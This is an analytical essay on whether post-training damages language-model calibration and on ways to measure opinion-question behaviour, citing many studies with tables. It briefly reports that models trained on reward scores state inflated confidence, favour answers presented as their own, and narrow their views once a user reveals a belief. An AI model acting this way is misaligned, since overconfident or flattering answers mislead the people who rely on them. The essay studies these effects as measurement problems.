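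The second premise is also too simple. How consistently a model answers factual questions is still some indication of whether it is right, as Ghosh and colleagues found. If GPT-4 had become a perfect chooser, its calibration graph would have had points only at 0% and 100%, but Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI 4 Introducing GPT-4*, thought the graph looked more like human miscalibration, in which people sort events into rough classes such as "highly unlikely", "50/50" and "probably". A post-trained model's answer probabilities probably still reflect some of the base model's forecasting, along with a strong tendency to pick one reply.

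### Was the base model calibrated to anything?

A moral realist can accept that nobody can check a moral answer neutrally, but not the rest of the third premise. For a realist, the claim that the model has lost calibration about meat makes sense even if no one could show that it was true.

A better reply to the argument doesn't depend on one's view of moral truth. The base model's 60% for "no" was a forecast of how a piece of text would continue, which anyone with the text can check. So the first premise allows it to be calibrated, and the third doesn't apply to it. If post-training replaces that forecast with a habit of saying "no", the model has lost something that could be calibrated. A researcher who used the model to simulate a survey has lost a working forecaster, and is in the same position as the spectator whose chess player has changed her style.

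Jang and colleagues give the clearest evidence of such a loss. They compared base and post-trained versions of three small models on five distributions stated in the prompt, including a fair coin and a 50/20/10/10/10 split among five options. After post-training, the average distance from the stated distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the effect can occur without training on rewards.

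They then followed one OLMo 2 model through its training. The distance between its separate answers and the target distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after the final reinforcement learning. The targets were artificial patterns rather than opinion survey results. These figures cover only the model's separate answers, and the main comparison of describing with sampling covers only post-trained models, so neither shows whether the ability to describe a distribution changed during training.

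Two further checks tie the effect to post-training rather than to additional training in general. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, but not taught to follow instructions did slightly better than the base model, with a distance of 0.168 against 0.203. Jang and colleagues also scaled the difference between a base model's weights and those of its post-trained version, then added it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it.

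All three base models did badly on both five-option targets, with distances of at least 0.30. *SimBench* found that base models' answers to real surveys are often little better than giving each option an equal share. For most opinion items, then, post-training took away a rather poor forecaster, although the base model's spread of answers may still have been closer to people's than the narrow one that replaced it.

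Being well calibrated to text doesn't guarantee calibration to anything else. The commenter justinpombrio gives an example under the LessWrong post *Are language models good at making predictions*. If people conventionally rounded the probabilities they write down to the nearest 10%, a model that predicted their writing perfectly would round too, so its stated forecasts of events would be imprecise.

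### A lost function or a mistaken belief?

Someone who calls talk of lost calibration a category error can accept all this and reply that losing a useful function isn't the same as forming a false belief. A racing expert who used to publish odds for every horse might now name only the horse she expects to win. Her readers would lose well-calibrated odds, but she wouldn't have become overconfident, and she might know as much about horses as before. Asking her for the odds would show whether she does.

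This reply seems right about the meat question. The move from 60% to 97% doesn't show that the model has become too sure that eating meat is acceptable. "Lost calibration" can mean that the model's answer probabilities no longer predict what people write, which is an ordinary claim that anyone can test. It can also mean that the model has become overconfident about meat, but that is a category error because it treats how often the model chooses an answer as how strongly it believes that answer.

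Borrowing the word "calibration" is harmless if everyone knows which claim it stands for. The philosopher Paul Ricœur was tempted to call a metaphor a kind of "planned category mistake". Sorensen and colleagues borrow the word in this deliberate way when they call a model "well-calibrated" to a population, since they define what they mean by it. But a reader who knows the word from forecasting may take "lost calibration" to mean that the model is overconfident.

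Mowshowitz imagined an interface that coloured each claim in a reply according to the model's confidence, so that users would know what to check, and he regretted that RLHF had damaged the probabilities it would need. He suggested having the post-trained model propose answers and the base model estimate how likely each was to be correct. This makes sense because post-training produces a second model and leaves the base model intact. If the developer releases only the assistant, users lose access to the base model's forecasts.

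### Asking for the odds on factual questions

We can rule out a problem with the racing expert's beliefs only if the odds she gives are still good. In 2023, Christiano predicted that GPT-4 would do much worse when it stated its uncertainty in words than when researchers read its output probabilities, and that the post-trained version would state its uncertainty about as well as the base model. If he was right about the second point, the loss of calibration shown on the graph would come from the way the model had to answer.

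Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested something very close to this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026). They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each in a base and a post-trained version. They read the probability of each answer and also asked for the model's confidence in three ways. They asked whether a given answer was true and read the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, or asked the model to choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". They did this for each of the four options, including the wrong ones.

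The table shows their expected calibration errors, averaged over the six models. The middle column is for post-trained models given the same plain prompt as the base models, and the last is for the conversational format that chatbots use.

| Source of the confidence | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
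| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Chosen phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Christiano was right that models do much worse when they state their confidence. But for all six models, the post-trained version was also worse than the base version on every measure. Having to choose one answer doesn't account for the whole loss of calibration on factual questions, because a model that states 60% for one option and 20% for another isn't choosing between them. The prompt format doesn't either, since most of the loss was already there with the plain prompt.

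The same study found an error unrelated to choosing. The researchers showed models an answer, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average gap was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they used phrases. Who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is right, so the gap is a fault in the models' confidence.

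The absolute figures call for some caution because the last column shows the opposite of what Tian and colleagues reported in 2023, that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. The difference may come from asking about every option. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it sees will have a very large error. That tendency could also explain part of the gap between the post-trained and base models, but it would still be a defect in how the post-trained models judge answers.

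A model may state high confidence because such replies were rewarded in training. The study cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that the models developers use to score replies often give confident ones higher scores whether or not they are correct. Training on such scores might teach a model to write "95%" without changing what it has learned about the question. But a stated 95% is a forecast whatever led the model to produce it, and if such answers are right only 60% of the time, the model is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. Post-training can therefore damage calibration on factual questions, and it is not a category error to say so.

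None of this shows that narrowing is itself a loss of calibration. If it were, training a model to vary its answers should restore its calibration. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) compared models trained to give one answer with models trained to give several, on medical diagnosis, programming and questions that require combining facts. The single-answer models kept repeating the same dominant answer, while the others covered more possibilities, but their top answers were about equally well calibrated. Adding a reward for calibration helped both, though in one comparison it helped the single-answer models more. A model's variety and calibration can therefore change separately, at least where there is a correct answer.

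Even supporters of the wider use of "miscalibration" leave this question open. Hu and colleagues write that the exact relationship between alignment training, diversity and measures of calibration still needs systematic research, and they accept that perfect calibration may not be desirable in every application.

### Three patterns to look for

For an opinion item, the equivalent of asking for the odds is to ask for a reported split. A researcher who has both the answer distribution and the reported split, before and after post-training, can distinguish three kinds of change:

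- The spread of answers falls, but the reported split stays accurate. The model has changed how it answers.
- The spread falls and the reported split gets worse too. The model has lost knowledge of the population, or at least the ability to report it.
- The favoured answer changes. The model now expresses a different view.

The next table gives invented figures for the meat question, on which 70% of the people in the survey answered "no".

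| | Chance of answering "no" | Reported share of people who say "no" | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 73% | |
| Post-trained model A | 97% | 72% | How it answers |
| Post-trained model B | 97% | 94% | How it answers, and its knowledge of people's opinions |
| Post-trained model C | 40% | 72% | The view it expresses |
| Post-trained model D | 3% | 45% | All of these |

Models A and B give identical answers to the meat question, so sampling those answers would never distinguish them. Model C's answers are as divided as the base model's, but in the other direction, so a measure of variety alone would miss the change. Model D shows that the changes can happen together.

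Only model B's reported split can be miscalibrated regardless of how anyone uses the number. It forecasts a 94% probability that a randomly chosen person will say "no", when the true figure is 70%. If it makes similar errors across many items, it has lost calibration in the literal sense. Model A has not, although a researcher who treats its answers as a simulated survey will get a bad result. Someone may think model C's "yes" is the wrong answer, or object that a company trained it to give that answer, but neither complaint is about calibration.

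Applying the test takes some care. A base model may not respond sensibly to a direct request for percentages, so the researcher might have it complete a sentence from a news report about a poll. The favoured answer can also switch for trivial reasons, such as the order of the options, especially if the base model was close to 50/50. A less accurate reported split doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge, since a little further training restored a similar ability in Dierking and colleagues' experiments.

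Existing studies seldom report everything the test needs. GPT-4o's results on the Pew items look like model A's: its answers are very narrow, and the splits it reports are much better. But a total variation distance of 0.22 puts more than a fifth of respondents under the wrong answer, and without figures for the base version we can't tell whether its knowledge of public opinion had improved or declined. *SimBench* supplies only one column of the table before post-training and only the other after it. Bhatia and colleagues measured changes in the view expressed but didn't ask the models how the public divides.

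## What can be measured on opinion questions instead?

Researchers can score a model's report of how opinion is split against a survey without knowing which opinion is correct. They can also test how well a model answers on someone else's behalf, how many views a reply covers, and how stable the model's own answer is.

### How well can models report public opinion?

A researcher can measure how accurately a language model estimates the split of opinion in a group. The researcher names the group, asks the model what percentage of it would choose each option, and compares the answer with survey results on each question, for instance by total variation distance. The researcher can also check calibration across many questions, or ask the model for ranges that each have a 90% chance of containing the survey result and see whether 90% of them do.

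Asking a model for percentages usually gives results closer to surveys than having it play respondents one at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using GPT-4o-mini, 84 policy questions and 20 groups of Americans. The stated percentages were closer to the survey in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

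Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found much the same when models predicted how annotators would divide over hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies. On examples where annotators were deeply divided, asking a model to state percentages worked better than sampling its answers repeatedly in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was usually better for the separate task of identifying the majority label. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse on the deeply divided examples than ordinary post-trained models built from the same base.

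The best current models are useful but uneven. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* scored 16 models on 250 questions that pollsters asked after the models' training had ended. The models were worth between 7 and 49 randomly chosen respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on older surveys, but the worst tenth of its answers accounted for half of its squared error. It was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey and between 13 and 79 on each of the other six survey programmes. It may therefore have memorised some published results, which makes new polls a fairer test.

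When the same model predicted the answers of groups such as women or Republicans, its estimates were only as informative as the answers of 27 respondents. Adding the result for the whole population to the prompt raised that number to 163. Much of the model's error had come from misjudging the country as a whole, and it could predict how groups differ from the average better than its unaided estimates showed.

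This measure depends on the quality of the survey. If some kinds of people refuse to take part, a model that correctly accounted for their opinions would score worse.

### Does training on surveys carry over to new questions?

Suh and colleagues trained base models to predict how 22 groups of Americans answered 3,229 Pew questions. Each prompt specified a group, and training pushed the model's next-token probabilities towards the share of that group that chose each answer. These probabilities serve as a forecast of the group's answers, even though the model never states a percentage.

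The table gives results for Llama-3-70B on Pew topics absent from training and on a survey by a different organisation. The figures are average distances from people's answers along the answer scale, so lower is better.

| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Before survey training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After survey training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
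| Fresh sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training also helped with groups left out of the training data. With the smaller Llama-2-7B, it closed 47% of the gap between the untrained model and a fresh sample of people for the groups used in training, and 45% for age groups, which were left out. The remaining gap is large. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring another of their models, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07 on the new Pew topics.

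Specialised training may no longer beat the strongest general models. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 countries. The model was given the national result for a question and predicted how a group's answers would differ from it. On new releases of familiar opinion surveys, it was as accurate as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On questions that were new to it, its error, measured by total variation distance, was 0.047, compared with 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5. Imam founded the company that is developing the model commercially and has not released its training data, but the result on new questions favours the competitors.

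An alternative to retraining a model is to correct its answers after it gives them. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), corrections learned from some surveys brought models' answers closer to people's on a different survey in 85% to 93% of the settings tested.

Survey training can also damage other abilities. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on Pew questions. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, and training on one topic nearly always helped with others. But the model became less accurate and less certain on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. A developer might therefore prefer a separate model for survey work.

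### Can a model answer for someone else?

Steerability is a model's ability to give the right answers, or the right distribution of answers, when the prompt describes or illustrates whose view the user wants. Wu and Bodhwani measure it by how much closer the model gets to a group's real answers when the prompt specifies that group. They stress that a large change in the answers isn't enough.

Suppose 50% of young people answer "no" when asked whether eating meat is wrong. The post-trained model answers "no" 97% of the time by default, which is 47 points too high for this group. Told to answer as a young person, it says "no" only 5% of the time, which is 45 points too low. Steering moved its answers by 92 points but brought them only two points closer to the group's. The model has probably replaced its default with a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions on which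 groups barely differ, where specifying a group should change the answers very little.

To check whether their survey-trained model used the group description, Suh and colleagues gave it the wrong level of education. Its predictions fitted worse the further the stated level was from the real one, as we would expect if it used the description. The base model, without survey training, showed no such pattern.

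Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, present a form of post-training with three aims:

- In-context steerability means adjusting the answer probabilities to new information in the prompt, such as a person's earlier answers.
- Coverage of valid outputs means producing many different acceptable answers where many exist.
- Distributional alignment means giving answers in the same proportions as a chosen target.

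The training data come from more than 40 sources, including surveys, ratings and random draws from known distributions. A typical training text describes a task and then lists several outputs from one source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. Before the first output, it usually sees only the description and the question, so it does best by matching the whole range of likely answers. Each answer it then sees is evidence about who is answering, and the model learns to use it to update its predictions.

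The researchers trained three base models this way and compared them with the original base models and with the developers' instruction-tuned versions. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. For the first two rows, the model predicted a person's World Values Survey answers after seeing some of that person's other answers. The last row gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers on international survey questions.

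| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted correctly | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Divergence from people's answers | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |

Calibration error can be measured in the usual way here, because the survey recorded each person's answers. Instruction tuning made Gemma's forecasts of those answers much less calibrated but barely changed their accuracy.

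Spectrum Tuning's advantage over base models is less consistent than its advantage over instruction-tuned ones. Across 21 comparisons of distributional alignment, it did better than the base model in ten, about equally well in ten and worse in one. It more clearly increases the share of probability placed on valid answers, which is more than 90% for spectrum-tuned models and about half for base models. But spectrum-tuned models are worse than instruction-tuned ones at general tasks and often fail to meet precise requirements such as a word limit.

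Steerability is easy to score only when there are data on the people whose views the model is asked to express. If a user asks for a Kantian's view of eating meat, no survey gives the right distribution, so someone has to judge whether the reply follows from Kant's ethics.

### Does a reply cover the reasonable views?

If a user doesn't ask for a particular person's view, the best reply may be one that sets out several. In the 2024 paper that also defined distributional pluralism, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call a model Overton pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

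To measure coverage, a researcher needs a list of reasonable views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two figures: the share of listed views that the reply includes, and the share of the reply's views that are on the list. Suppose the list for the meat question has four views, and a reply presents five, three of which are on the list. The reply covers 75% of the listed views, but only 60% of its own views are on the list. Without the second figure, a model could improve its score by adding views that nobody holds.

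In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' replies to 60 questions represented their views. They grouped the participants by opinion and calculated the share of groups whose ratings of a reply passed a threshold. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that a reply represented every group. Lake and colleagues found that post-training makes two-sided replies more common, but mentioning a view evidently isn't enough to make the people who hold it feel represented. Bland replies don't help either, since the models with higher scores tended to be less politically neutral, according to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026).

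The hardest part is deciding which views belong on the list. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. These criteria can conflict. With a popularity threshold of 10%, the list would include the belief that the Earth is flat if enough people held it, and would leave out a well-argued moral view held by 3%. The researchers allow developers to filter out views on other grounds, such as safety, but someone then has to defend the filter. They also warn of false balance, where a reply makes a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, and a survey could check that part of the reply.

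The score also depends on how finely the researcher divides opinion. Suppose one of the four views about meat is that farming harms the environment. Splitting it into climate and land use makes five views, and a reply that mentions only climate, which might have fully covered the original view, now misses one. The instructions given to the judge matter too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to present several views, then tested them on a benchmark in which another model judges whether a whole reply represents one user's opinion. The researchers thought this unsuitable for replies with several views, so they changed the judge's instructions, and scores under the two versions aren't comparable.

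### Does the answer survive rewording?

A stability test measures how much a model's answers depend on a question's wording rather than its meaning. A researcher asks the same question in several ways and compares the answer distributions. Suppose three versions of the meat question produce "no" with probabilities of 97%, 95% and 40%. The total variation distances between the three pairs are 0.02, 0.57 and 0.55, which average 0.38. An average of zero would mean that the wording made no difference.

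Larger models seem fairly stable on questions of value. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The models were relatively consistent in all four respects, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording 18 items also hardly changed eight models' average scores. Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, though, so comparing answers item by item is safer.

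A model that answers "no" to everything will pass any stability test made only of paraphrases, so the test should also reverse the question and shuffle the options. But some changes of wording should alter the answer. "Is it wrong to eat meat from factory farms?" adds a relevant fact to "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and a model that answers both in exactly the same way might be failing to account for it.

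A model's answer can also depend on what users say about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the views in real online discussions once the user had revealed a belief. A test that changes only the question would not detect this effect.

### Can a scoring rule reward honest opinions?

Economists face a similar problem when they pay people for opinions that nobody can verify. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score has two parts:

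score = ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share for it) + sum over answers of actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Its average is a geometric mean because it comes from averaging logarithms. The second part rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction. Prelec's general version can give the second part a different weight.

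The rule works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone in a large survey starts out believing that either 30% or 70% of respondents think eating meat is wrong, and that both are equally likely. A woman who thinks it is wrong should then give the 70% figure a probability of 0.7, since people who share her view are more common if it is true. She predicts that 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% will say it is wrong. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks it isn't wrong predicts that 42% will say it is.

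If everyone is honest, the first part of the score is as follows.

| | Answering "yes" | Answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| If 30% of people say "yes" | −0.43 | 0.28 |
| If 70% of people say "yes" | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| What the woman expects on average | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The woman expects a better score from saying "yes", which is her real opinion. If the true share is 30%, she will lose points this time, but she could not have known that when she answered. The rule rewards honest answers whether or not they are right about meat, so a whole population could score well and still be mistaken.

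Prelec proves that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, provided there are so many respondents that one answer barely affects the totals. Respondents must also start with the same beliefs about the population and treat their own opinions as evidence about it, as the woman does.

These assumptions fail for copies of one language model. Suppose a researcher runs the post-trained model 1,000 times, and it says "no" in 97% of the runs. The copies differ only in the random numbers used to sample their answers, so a copy that says "yes" has no private opinion that could inform its prediction about the others. If all the copies correctly predict a 97/3 split, both answers score ln 1 = 0, and the rule favors neither. If they all predict 90/10 instead, "no" scores 0.07 and "yes" scores -1.20, but this difference comes from the copies' shared prediction error, not from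 honesty.

Training a model on this score would break another assumption, because a change to the model's weights changes every copy's answers at once.

Using different models would help only if they had enough independent information. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* suggests that they have little, at least about public opinion. On the older surveys, its 16 models together were worth about 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. Averaging two runs of the same model increased its worth by only 1% to 3%.

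The truth serum is better suited to the people whose answers researchers use to train or test models, since they do have private opinions. The second part of the score is useful for models even without the first. It is the log score with its sign reversed, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction, so it can measure how closely a model's reported split matches a survey of people.
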